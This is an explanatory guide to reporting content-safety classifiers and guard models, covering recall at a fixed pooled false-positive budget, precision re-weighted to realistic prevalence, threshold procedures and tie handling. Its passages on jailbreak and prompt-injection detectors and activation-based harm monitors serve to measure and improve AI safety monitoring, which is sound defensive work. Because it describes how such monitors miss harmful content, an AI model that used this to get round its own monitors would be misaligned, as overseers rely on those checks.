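# Reporting Content-Safety Classifiers for Deployment: Recall at a Fixed Pooled False-Positive Budget and Precision Re-weighted to Realistic Prevalence

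## What a classifier's error rates do and do not say

A content-safety classifier is a program that predicts whether a text is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to screen what users type, what the chatbot replies, or both, and social platforms use them to screen posts. Many of the newer classifiers are themselves language models, known as guard models or guards. Developers usually publish a classifier's scores on a test set of texts already labeled harmful or harmless. Harmful texts are far more common in most of these test sets than in real use, so the scores don't carry over directly to a live service. To get usable figures from such a test, a deployer (whoever puts the classifier into service) can hold false alarms to a fixed budget and measure what share of harmful texts the classifier still catches, then calculate what share of its flags would be correct at a realistic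 rate of harm.

### From a score to a flag

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide documents a typical classifier. It takes text or an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, a yes or no for each category, and one overall yes or no. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for "violence", which gets a yes, and 0.38 for "graphic violence", which gets a no. A single cut-off anywhere between those two scores would produce that result.

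The classifier flags an item as harmful when the item's score exceeds this cut-off, called the threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, and some of the added flags will usually be wrong. Developers ship a default threshold, but a deployer who can see the scores can set another, though doing so requires its own data. OpenAI advises treating the scores as signals for the application's own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

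Some products return much coarser scores. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, reports that Azure AI Content Safety returns whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google Model Armor returns whole numbers from 0 to 3, and LakeraGuard returns one of five named levels. Four possible scores allow only three thresholds that separate some scores from others. Guards built on language models often return just a word, "safe" or "unsafe", which *TWGuard* (2026) describes as a prediction with a fixed decision threshold. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can still recover a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. If the model assigns 0.3 to "unsafe" and 0.7 to "safe", the score is 0.3, and picking the more likely word is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5.

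### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Take an invented test set of 12,000 prompts. Of these, 2,000 are harmful, 9,000 are ordinary harmless prompts, and 1,000 are hard benign prompts: harmless text that resembles harmful text, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. At its default threshold an invented classifier gives these results:

| Kind of prompt | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
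|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Ordinary harmless | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 |
| Hard benign | 1,000 | 220 | 780 |
| All | 12,000 | 2,200 | 9,800 |

Each prompt has one of four outcomes. The 1,800 flagged harmful prompts are true positives, and the 200 unflagged ones are false negatives, or misses. The 400 flagged harmless prompts are false positives, or false alarms, and the 9,600 unflagged ones are true negatives.

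Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The pooled rate, which covers both kinds of harmless prompt, is 400 of 10,000, or 4%. Together, 90% recall and 4% false positives are the classifier's operating point, and each threshold produces its own. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 1,800 of 2,200, or 81.8%. Prevalence is the share of items in real traffic that are harmful. The harmful share of the test set, 2,000 of 12,000 or about 17%, only reflects how many prompts of each kind the tester chose to collect.

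Recall is calculated only from the harmful row of the table and the false-positive rate only from the harmless rows, so neither depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless items, but precision does. If the tester removes a random half of the harmful prompts, the classifier flags 900 of the remaining 1,000, so recall is still 90%, and the false-positive rate is still 4%. Precision drops from 81.8% to 69.2% (900 of 1,300), although the classifier and the threshold are the same. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, also depends on the class ratio. It is 95% in the full example, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 83%.

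Recall and the pooled false-positive rate do not depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless text, but they do depend on the mix of text within each class. The invented classifier flags 2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 22% of hard ones. Its pooled false-positive rate is 4% because ordinary prompts outnumber hard ones nine to one, and with equal numbers of each it would be 12%. Recall likewise applies only to harmful text like that in the test set. A classifier that catches 90% of blunt requests may catch far fewer disguised ones.

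Precision can be very low in real traffic when few posts are harmful. In the benchmark study *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a set of randomly drawn posts. Several general-purpose models flagged far more, including Gemma 3, which flagged 55.1% in its worst setting. Even if Gemma 3 had caught every harmful post, only about 4% of its flags (2.4/55.1) would have been correct. A short formula gives precision at any prevalence from recall and the false-positive rate.

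None of these rates means much alone. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. At the other extreme, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports a model with 72.3% precision on a hate-speech test but only 6.1% recall, so it missed nearly all the hate speech.

### Why default thresholds make comparisons hard

Published tables usually compare classifiers at their default thresholds, and developers choose those defaults very differently. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran four open guards on identical items from six safety benchmarks. Each benchmark contributed about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. These are the averages across benchmarks:

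| Guard | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

WildGuard catches far more harmful content than Llama Guard 3 but raises almost three times as many false alarms. The guards could differ in separation (how well their scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, regardless of threshold) or in strictness (how readily they flag items at the thresholds their developers chose). Lowering Llama Guard 3's threshold would raise both its recall and its false alarms, and at WildGuard's false-positive rate, its recall might be higher or lower than WildGuard's. One operating point per guard isn't enough to tell which. WildGuard is easier to compare with Aegis because it both misses less harmful content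 and raises fewer false alarms.

The table allows only a rough comparison. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu notes that it misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark that covers fourteen. Lowering its threshold would probably catch only some of those items. The developers of WildGuard and Aegis trained them on data that overlap with the benchmarks of the same names, which may inflate both models' scores. Still, the spread in operating points seems too wide for these problems to explain, and newer guards also vary a lot. *Exstill* (2026), a company paper that presents two of the company's own guards, reports false-positive rates of 6.8% for Llama Guard 4 and between 17.8% and 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard.

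Which guard looks best also depends on how common harmful items are in the traffic. Hu combines the two errors into one loss, (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the prevalence and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. With λ = 1 and half the items harmful, WildGuard has the lowest loss at 0.120, followed by Aegis at 0.177, Llama Guard 3 at 0.197 and ShieldGemma at 0.270. At a prevalence of 1%, ShieldGemma has the lowest loss at 0.043, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 0.051, while WildGuard's is 0.131. But a classifier that never flagged anything would do better than all of them at that prevalence, with a loss of 0.010. Equal weights are therefore hard to defend when harm is rare, and a deployer who still installs a guard must think a miss is worth many false alarms.

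A classifier's recall depends on its threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set a guard's threshold to give various false-positive rates on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured recall on 105 harmful requests. The guard caught 24% at a false-positive rate of 1%, 45% at 2% and 68% at 10%, and a table could report any of these as its recall. A fine-tuned version of the same guard caught 89% at the 1% setting and more than the original at every other setting. Since the false-positive rates were equal, its higher recall shows that it separated harmful requests from WildChat's harmless text better. This advantage depends on the harmless text used, because at the 1% setting the fine-tuned version flagged 9.4% of the hard benign prompts in XSTest, while the original flagged 0.4%.

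Rankings can mislead badly when classifiers are not compared at the same strictness. On 600 English prompts, *SEA-SafeguardBench* reports an F1 score of 81.1 for the guard LionGuard-2 and 68.1 for OpenAI's moderation service. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single operating point. At those operating points, LionGuard-2 flagged 46.2% of the harmless prompts and OpenAI's service flagged 5.2%. The published figures imply recall of about 91% for LionGuard-2 and 54% for OpenAI's service. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, OpenAI's service is slightly ahead, 88.0 to 85.6. On 600 prompts that gap is small enough to be a tie, but it does not support a thirteen-point lead for LionGuard-2. The test set had 349 harmful prompts, so a program that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 73.6, higher than that of OpenAI's service.

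Two releases of one Polish guard show the same effect on real traffic. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 overreacted to text about crime and that version 1.1 differs only in a fix to the threshold calibration. Both versions were run on 3,000 randomly drawn user prompts. Precision rose from 67.3% to 77.7%, and the published percentages imply that false alarms fell from 36 to 19 and correct flags from 74 to 66. (The paper's false-positive rates, 1.20% and 0.63%, divide by all 3,000 prompts instead of only the harmless ones, but so few are harmful that this hardly matters.) On a benchmark made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. Version 1.1 is mostly a less strict version of the same classifier, so it would look like an improvement on the user prompts alone and a regression on the benchmark alone. The area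 under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate harmful from harmless prompts, also fell on that benchmark, from 0.974 to 0.959. Moving a threshold can't change that area, so the fix probably changed the scores somewhat too.

Two published comparisons also rank Bielik Guard and the smallest Qwen3Guard in opposite orders. On the 3,000 user prompts, Wróbel and colleagues found 77.7% precision for Bielik Guard, their own model, and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) then ran the same two guards on a public test set that is 43.7% harmful, where Qwen3Guard scored much higher, with an F1 of 0.766 to Bielik Guard's 0.475. They conclude that each result is correct for the traffic it was measured on and that the ranking doesn't transfer from one to the other.

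That conclusion seems right, but the class ratio can't be the whole explanation, because the false-positive rates also changed and they don't depend on the class ratio. Qwen3Guard flagged 8.5% of the harmless items in the public set and 17.2% of the harmless user prompts, while Bielik Guard flagged 19.7% and 0.6%. The harmless texts were different. Górski and colleagues had also refitted Bielik Guard's thresholds, and they counted Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", as safe.

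*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), an audit of a live platform, describes precision as how much of what the service flags is harmful, and recall as how much of the harmful content it flags. A deployer needs to know the recall when false alarms stay at a level the service can tolerate, and the precision when harmful items are as rare as they are in the service's own traffic. The default figures in the invented example provide neither, because nobody has yet asked whether a 4% false-positive rate is tolerable, and the 81.8% precision assumes that one prompt in six is harmful.

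## Choosing the harmless examples and the false-positive budget

A deployer can't judge whether a 4% false-positive rate is tolerable without knowing which harmless text it was measured on. The invented classifier's pooled rate can be anything from 2%, if all the harmless prompts are ordinary, to 22%, if they are all hard. The mix of ordinary and hard prompts therefore has to be settled before the false-positive budget, which is the highest pooled rate the deployer will accept.

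### Three ways to weight the pool

The pooled false-positive rate is a weighted average of the rates on each kind of harmless text:

FPR = Σ wₖ × FPRₖ

Here FPRₖ is the share of kind k that the classifier flags, wₖ is the weight of that kind in the pool, and the weights add up to 1. The rates depend on the classifier and its threshold, but the weights are the tester's choice. Three common-sense choices give very different results for the invented classifier at its default threshold:

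| Weighting | Ordinary harmless | Hard benign | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By test rows | 90% | 10% | 4.0% |
| Equally by dataset | 50% | 50% | 12.0% |
| By share of real traffic (invented) | 99% | 1% | 2.2% |

When a tester puts all the harmless items in one file and counts the flags, the pooled rate weights each kind of item by the number of test rows the tester happened to collect. If the tester doubled the number of hard prompts just to measure them more precisely, the pooled rate would rise from 4% to 5.6% with no change in the classifier.

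Weighting datasets equally stops one large dataset from dominating the average, but it can make a classifier's false-positive rate look too low if most of the datasets are easy. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a classifier called HERALD on seven harmless datasets and averages the results. The version built on a Llama model flags 1.2% on average. It flags nothing in the code or school mathematics datasets, but 5.3% of Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. An assistant whose traffic resembled Alpaca would see more than four times the average rate. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) also weights its five datasets equally, but two are mathematics and one is programming, a mix that few services see in their traffic.

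Weighting each kind of harmless example by its share of a service's harmless traffic gives the false-positive rate to expect on that service. The deployer draws a random sample of its harmless traffic, sorts it into kinds, and uses the shares as weights. It can then reuse the per-kind rates from an existing test, provided the test items of each kind resemble the real ones. In the running example, if hard prompts are 1% of the service's harmless traffic instead of the test's 10%, the pooled rate drops from 4% to 2.2% (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 22%).

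This only works if the test's publisher breaks the rate down. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports that its Russian and English guard flags 1.6% of harmless requests in clean Russian and 26.2% of those typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Across the whole suite of benchmarks, the false-positive rate is 26.8%. A service where 1% of harmless requests have the wrong layout and the rest are in clean Russian could estimate its false-positive rate at about 1.8% from the first two figures, but not from the 26.8% alone.

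### Deriving the budget from what a flag sets off

The harm from a false positive depends on what the service does with a flag, so each possible action needs its own false-positive budget. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard for user prompts, leaves that decision to the application. The application may block the prompt, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or pass it to a human reviewer, and different applications may apply different thresholds to the same scores.

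When people review the flags, the number they can check sets the budget. Suppose the example service receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which about 1,000 are harmful, and its reviewers can check 2,000 flags a day. The service should reserve 1,000 of those checks in case the classifier catches every harmful prompt. That leaves 1,000 checks for false alarms among 99,000 harmless prompts, so the budget is about 1%. In general, if H of N prompts are harmful and reviewers can check C flags, the budget is (C − H) / (N − H).

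The default threshold is too loose for this service. At a pooled false-positive rate of 2.2%, it would produce about 2,180 false alarms and 900 correct flags a day, but the team can check only 2,000 flags a day. The rate the team can handle is sensitive to the guess about how many prompts are harmful. If there were 1,500 harmful prompts a day, the team could handle a false-positive rate of only about 0.5%.

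Automatic blocking needs no reviewers, so the limit is how many harmless requests the service is willing to refuse. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers give an idea of what a large company accepts. They screen conversations with its chatbot Claude for help with chemical and other weapons, a much narrower task than general content safety. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which the paper calls impractically high. A later version, aimed only at chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly drawn conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer system on a month of production traffic.

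Escalation can have a much looser false-positive budget than blocking, because a second check can still clear the item. In the 2026 system, a classifier that needs very little compute runs on the chatbot's internal activations in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, over a hundred times the share that the system finally refuses. Most of those escalations must be false alarms, but users never notice them, and their main drawback is the extra computing time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this tolerance makes a low-compute and fairly weak first stage usable. A deployer should set the budget for such a stage according to how much second-stage compute is available.

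The false-positive budget for logging can be even higher, as long as nobody has to read the log. If analysts do read it, their time limits the budget, as it does for reviewers.

A service can also apply two budgets to one set of scores. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, allows a detector to flag 10% of legitimate sessions but block only 1%. In its results, the same detection pipeline caught 26% of fraud at a review budget of 1%, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. The same trade-off applies to content safety, where a deployer that can review more flags, or check them automatically, can catch more harm.

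### The unit of counting

A report also has to state what the false-positive budget is a percentage of, such as messages or conversations. The chance of a false alarm is higher for a whole conversation than for a single message. At a rate of 0.1% per message, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 30 messages is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. To keep that chance at 1%, the service would need a rate of about 0.034% per message, or about one in 3,000.

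Errors are probably not independent in practice. A nurse asking about overdoses may set off the classifier several times in one conversation, while someone planning a holiday never does. This clustering lowers the share of conversations with a false alarm but increases the number of false alarms in each affected conversation. If the classifier flags either every message in a conversation or none, flagging 0.1% of messages affects 0.1% of conversations. The true share of 30-message conversations with a false alarm is between 0.1% and 3%, and the per-message rate alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

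A deployer can avoid the independence assumption by testing whole conversations. The deployer takes the highest score in each harmless conversation and sets the threshold so that the desired share of those maximum scores exceeds it. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a detector of coordinated probing in network traffic, sets its threshold this way, using the maximum scores of 299 harmless request streams and a target of one false alarm per hundred complete streams. According to the paper, the guarantee only holds for streams of comparable length. The same limit applies to conversations, since a longer one gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

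Some classifiers have many chances to raise a false positive even within one reply. The Constitutional Classifiers of 2026 check a reply repeatedly while the chatbot is writing it, and a single flag stops everything that follows. For such a system, the false-positive rate per check would be a poor measure of how many harmless replies it cuts off.

Anthropic's two production figures use different units. The 0.38% from 2025 is a share of conversations and counts only refusals beyond those the chatbot already made, while the 0.05% from 2026 is a share of queries. If conversations averaged eight queries and errors were independent, 0.05% per query would be about 0.4% per conversation, so the change of unit alone could explain the whole apparent improvement.

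The 2026 paper offers a better comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design on production traffic and found a refusal rate of 0.073%. From that baseline, the newest system's 0.05% is a cut of about a third, rather than the almost nine-tenths implied by starting from 0.38%. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, though not all the designs were guarding the same chatbot. The newest system's main advantages over those two were that it needed less computation and resisted attacks better.

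### Harmful items in the harmless pool

Both production figures are shares of all traffic, including harmful requests, so they count some correct refusals. When harm is very rare, they therefore slightly overestimate the false-positive rate. The same problem affects any test set with harmful items mislabeled as harmless. Each correct flag on these items counts as a false positive and uses up part of the budget.

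Mislabeled prompts in the harmless pool hardly matter when the budget is large, but they can make measured recall far too low when it is small. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 harmless prompts in the running example are actually harmful. A budget of 1% allows 100 flags. If the classifier catches 90% of the mislabeled prompts, they use up 45 of those flags and leave 55 for real false alarms, so the threshold is stricter than the deployer intended. A budget of 0.1% allows only 10 flags, so the classifier must leave at least 40 of the 50 mislabeled prompts unflagged. If those 50 are typical of harmful prompts, its measured recall can't be much above 20%, however good it is. More generally, if a share ε of the pool is mislabeled, recall at a budget b is at most about b/ε. Mislabeled items are often borderline and score lower than typical harmful ones, so the real limit is usually higher.

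Several recent papers have found such items, although none gives a reliable rate. The *SingProbe Technical Report* calls its false-positive rates "apparent" because nobody had fully checked its five harmless datasets for unsafe content. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its guard's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels and concludes that the true false-positive rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate, though developers have an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion about their own model. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), an audit of a detector for malicious instructions hidden in the text that an AI system reads, provides a clearer case. Two of the eight sampled items were anomalous, which the paper rightly says is not a rate estimate, and one of the two, labeled benign, was an explicit request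 for software to hijack a vehicle's control system.

To fix the problem, a deployer needs to re-read only the flagged items, because only those can count as false positives. At a 1% budget, that means about 100 prompts instead of all 10,000. The deployer should then remove the harmful ones and set the threshold again, repeating the check if new items cross it. The readers shouldn't know which classifier flagged an item. In a comparison of two classifiers, they should re-read the flags of both, or the corrections will favor the one whose flags were re-read.

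### Real traffic or hard cases

The main argument for a pool that resembles real traffic is that the budget is meant to limit reviewers' work or wrongly refused requests in that traffic. A threshold that meets the budget on other text may miss it badly in use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this error in *Beyond AUROC* for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. They tested four detectors that read a chatbot's internal signals and one simpler baseline, each on four chatbots. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users.

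One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users, depending on the chatbot. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chatbot exceeded 5%. The small number of Dolly prompts used to set the thresholds doesn't explain these high rates, because MTK thresholds based on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower ones. Thresholds also transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly. Allowing the extra false alarms had also inflated the detection rates. For one chatbot, MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% when its threshold was set on ToxicChat instead.

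A threshold that produces no false alarms in calibration can still produce them on new text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guardrail that compares the text of AI agents' replies. Its thresholds flagged none of the 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, the same thresholds flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

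A deployer can also usually collect thousands of harmless messages from its own service long before it has a decent sample of harmful ones. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), which deals with security classifiers, sets scores using only harmless traffic. It argues that this pool is larger and more directly measurable, and that using it avoids having to describe how attackers behave.

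But a traffic-like pool has a serious weakness, because its false-positive rate barely reflects how the classifier treats rare kinds of text. If hard prompts make up 1% of the invented service's harmless traffic, the classifier could go from flagging 22% of them to flagging all of them, and the pooled rate would rise only from 2.2% to 3%. The people who write such prompts, who may include doctors, novelists and security researchers, would then find the service useless.

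A chemistry company would learn little from a false-positive rate measured on general traffic. Anthropic's 2025 system added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on general traffic, but it blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat. On harmless exam questions, the false-positive rate rose with difficulty, from 1.50% on the chemistry part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to 26.05% on the chemistry part of GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

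Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, make the strongest case for hard examples. They tested on 15 open chatbots whether classifiers that read a chatbot's internal activations detect harm better than the chatbot's refusals do. Their main test set has 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones, all reworded to make them harder to classify. The harmless prompts are 300 ordinary requests in jailbreak-style wrapping and 236 simple instructions with a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

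The comparison needs a common false-positive budget, and here the chatbot supplies it. The median chatbot refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. For each chatbot, the researchers set every classifier's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as that chatbot had refused, and then counted how many harmful prompts the classifier caught. One of the classifiers was a linear probe, a simple statistical model that they trained on 2,000 examples of each class and applied to the activations at the end of the user's request. For comparison they also ran the guard model Llama Guard 3. These are the median differences in recall between each classifier and the chatbot's refusals, in percentage points:

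| Harmless prompts used to set the budget | Linear probe | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 536 | −2.0 | +6.8 |
| Only those with jailbreak-style wrapping | −7.9 | +6.4 |
| Only those with alarming words | +47.1 | +3.1 |

The probe looks very strong when the false-positive budget covers only harmless prompts that sound alarming. Its training data included many such prompts, so it rarely flagged them and could run at a very loose threshold without exceeding the budget. At that threshold, however, it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping, while the chatbots refused only 4%. Its false-positive rate over all 536 harmless prompts was roughly 35%. The probe's false alarms had mostly shifted to a kind of text that the budget didn't cover. Llama Guard 3's advantage varied much less with the choice of pool, so that choice can determine which of two classifiers appears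 better.

Mishra and colleagues also set thresholds on clean prompts (harmless prompts without the rewording), of which the median chatbot refused 1%. At these thresholds, the probe flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%, and two versions of an earlier activation-based classifier flagged 30% to 40%. The chatbots themselves refused 4.5%. The probe also flagged more than 70% of the disguised harmful prompts that the chatbots had answered, but its high false-positive rate makes this result less impressive. The researchers conclude that deployers should set thresholds on hard benign data.

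That advice goes too far if it means using hard data alone. No ordinary service has traffic in which more than half of the harmless requests are reworded in a jailbreak style. If reworded prompts made up 1% of harmless traffic, a classifier that flags 1% of clean prompts and 35% of reworded ones would have a pooled rate of 1.3%, slightly over a 1% budget. If they made up 20%, the rate would be 7.8%. The pooled rate therefore depends on the share of reworded prompts, which the deployer can estimate from its own traffic. Setting the whole budget on hard prompts would make most services use a much stricter threshold than they need and miss harmful content as a result. The hard prompts in this study are also partly artificial. Language models wrote and checked the alarming ones, and the researchers read only a few of them.

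The findings of Tehabsim and Mishra are compatible. In both studies, the thresholds failed because the calibration text was easier than the later text, which was real traffic in one study and a deliberately difficult test in the other. Neither result shows that one pool is enough for every purpose.

The best approach is probably to set the main budget on traffic-like text and add a separate limit for each kind of hard benign text that matters to the service. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, choosing the thresholds that caught the most attacks while raising the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of hard benign prompts. It also capped the rate on single-turn WildChat queries at 5%. With separate limits, a good result on common text can't hide a bad one on rare text, as it can in a single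 weighted average. Other people can also repeat tests that use public collections such as WildChat, whereas a company can rarely publish its own users' messages.

For the invented service, this means a false-positive budget of 1% over a pool of 99% ordinary and 1% hard prompts, with the rate on hard prompts reported next to it. The classifier's default threshold gives a false-positive rate of 2.2% on that pool, so the service needs a stricter threshold and will lose some recall.

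## Setting the threshold and reporting recall

An evaluator sets the threshold at the score that only the budgeted number of harmless items exceed. Recall at that false-positive budget is the share of harmful items that score above the threshold.

### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on every item in the harmless pool and save the scores without rounding them.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
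3. Multiply the budget by the number of items and round down. The result, k, is the number of false positives allowed.
4. Set the threshold equal to the score in position k + 1. The classifier flags only scores above the threshold, so it flags at most k harmless items.
5. Freeze the threshold.
6. Run the classifier on a separate set of harmful items and count the share that it flags.

In the running example, a 1% budget on 10,000 harmless prompts allows 100 false positives, so the threshold is the 101st highest score among those prompts. The 100 false positives are 30 ordinary prompts and 70 hard ones. Of the 2,000 harmful prompts, 1,400 score above the threshold, so recall is 70%.

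| Threshold | Ordinary flagged | Hard flagged | Pooled rate, by test rows | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 180 (2%) | 220 (22%) | 4% | 90% |
| Set for a 1% budget | 30 (0.33%) | 70 (7%) | 1% | 70% |

The stricter threshold removes 300 false alarms and loses 400 correct flags.

This count gives every test row the same weight. In the service's own harmless traffic, where only 1% of prompts are hard, the new threshold would flag about 0.4% (0.99 × 0.33% + 0.01 × 7%). To apply the budget to that traffic directly, the evaluator weights each harmless item by its kind's share of the traffic divided by the number of test items of that kind. The evaluator then goes down the sorted list, adding up weights until the total reaches 1%. Each ordinary prompt counts 11 times as much as a hard one. A threshold that flagged 80 ordinary and 120 hard prompts would reach exactly 1%, with recall between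 70% and 90%.

The example keeps the stricter threshold anyway, because a rate of 0.4% would still be within the reviewers' limit of about 0.5% if there were 1,500 harmful prompts a day instead of 1,000.

The false-positive rate on the pool used to set the threshold matches the budget by construction, so checking the threshold requires a second set of harmless items. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports this check as the measured false-positive rate divided by its target, so a value of 2 means twice as many false positives as planned. A confidence interval is needed to judge how much of any difference from 1 could be due to chance.

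*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a language model reads), using a test pool of about 24,000 items. At its default threshold of 0.5, Meta's PromptGuard detector flagged 2.9% of the harmless items and caught 22.8% of the attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.999 lowered the false-positive rate only to 1.8%. At a threshold of 0.99988, the rate was about 1% and recall was 12.8%. The paper's own detector had 94.8% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but its recall fell to 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%.

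Jacob and colleagues set these thresholds on the same items they tested on, and they recommend that others use separate validation data. Reusing the test items probably matters little at 1%. But at 0.05%, the budget allows at most a dozen false positives in a pool of that size, so a few unusual items can move the threshold a lot.

### Ties and coarse scores

When several harmless items share the score at the cut-off, the classifier has to flag all of them or none. Under step 4 it flags none, so the actual false-positive rate can be below the budget. This happened in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, where the threshold was just above the fourth-highest of 192 harmless scores. That threshold allows up to three false positives, but there were none, so the four highest scores must have been identical, probably because several replies had copied the same text. When ties lower the rate in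 this way, a report should give the actual rate next to the budget.

Ties are unavoidable when a product returns only a few levels. Suppose the invented classifier returned whole numbers from 0 to 3, with 60 harmless prompts scoring 3 and another 180 scoring 2. Flagging only the 3s gives a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and adding the 2s raises it to 2.4%. No threshold gives exactly 1%, so the deployer should use the stricter threshold and report recall at a false-positive rate of 0.6%.

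Sometimes a detector can meet the false-positive budget only by flagging nothing. One of the smaller detectors that Jacob and colleagues trained caught 31.5% of attacks at a 0.1% budget. At 0.05%, they recorded its recall as zero, because the only threshold that met the budget was the maximum score, 1.0, at which the detector flagged nothing.

### Why rates must be counted

As the threshold moves, the false-positive rate changes in steps, one item or one group of tied items at a time. Some software interpolates linearly between these steps and reports values that no threshold produces.

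*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* found this error in the published results for DonkeyRail, the guardrail it tests. The operating points for all 21 versions of the classifier came from interpolation. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate or the recall of every version, and the false-positive rate of 19. The largest error the paper describes is for a version that applies a single threshold to one measure of text similarity. Its published false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.500, but it had flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless items, a rate of 0.015.

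The size of the error makes sense for a classifier with one cut, which gives only two scores. Every threshold between those scores flags the same 23 of the 1,500 harmless items (1.5%), and a threshold below both flags all of them. Linear interpolation halfway between 1.5% and 100% gives a rate of about 50%. For a version with a smoother score, the error was small, 2.2% instead of 1.9%.

Another kind of interpolation, between two real operating points, gives a recall that a service could achieve on average by flagging some prompts at random. In the example with four levels, the service could flag every prompt that scores 3 and a random two-ninths of those that score 2. It would then flag all 60 harmless prompts that score 3 and, on average, 40 of the 180 that score 2, for a total of 100 false positives. But few services would want to treat two messages with the same score differently at random,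 so a report shouldn't assume this random flagging.

An evaluator can safely use interpolation to choose a candidate threshold if they then count what it flags. Jacob and colleagues did this and accepted any threshold whose counted false-positive rate was within 25% of the target. Their "1%" can therefore mean anything from 0.75% to 1.25%, which is a loose tolerance for comparing detectors with similar performance.

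### Why saturated scores lose recall

A score is saturated when most items get a value very close to 0 or 1. Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict often have this problem. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a guard and ran it with and without reasoning on nine safety test sets. In both cases they took the score from the probabilities the model gave to "safe" and "unsafe" as its final answer. These are the averages:

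| | Accuracy at default threshold | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 3% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 80.6% | 13.8% | 32.2% | 46.0% |
| Without reasoning | 76.9% | 40.0% | 54.8% | 62.6% |

At its default threshold, the reasoning version also had a recall of 76.9%, but it flagged 15.3% of harmless items. With a 1% false-positive budget, its recall fell by more than four-fifths.

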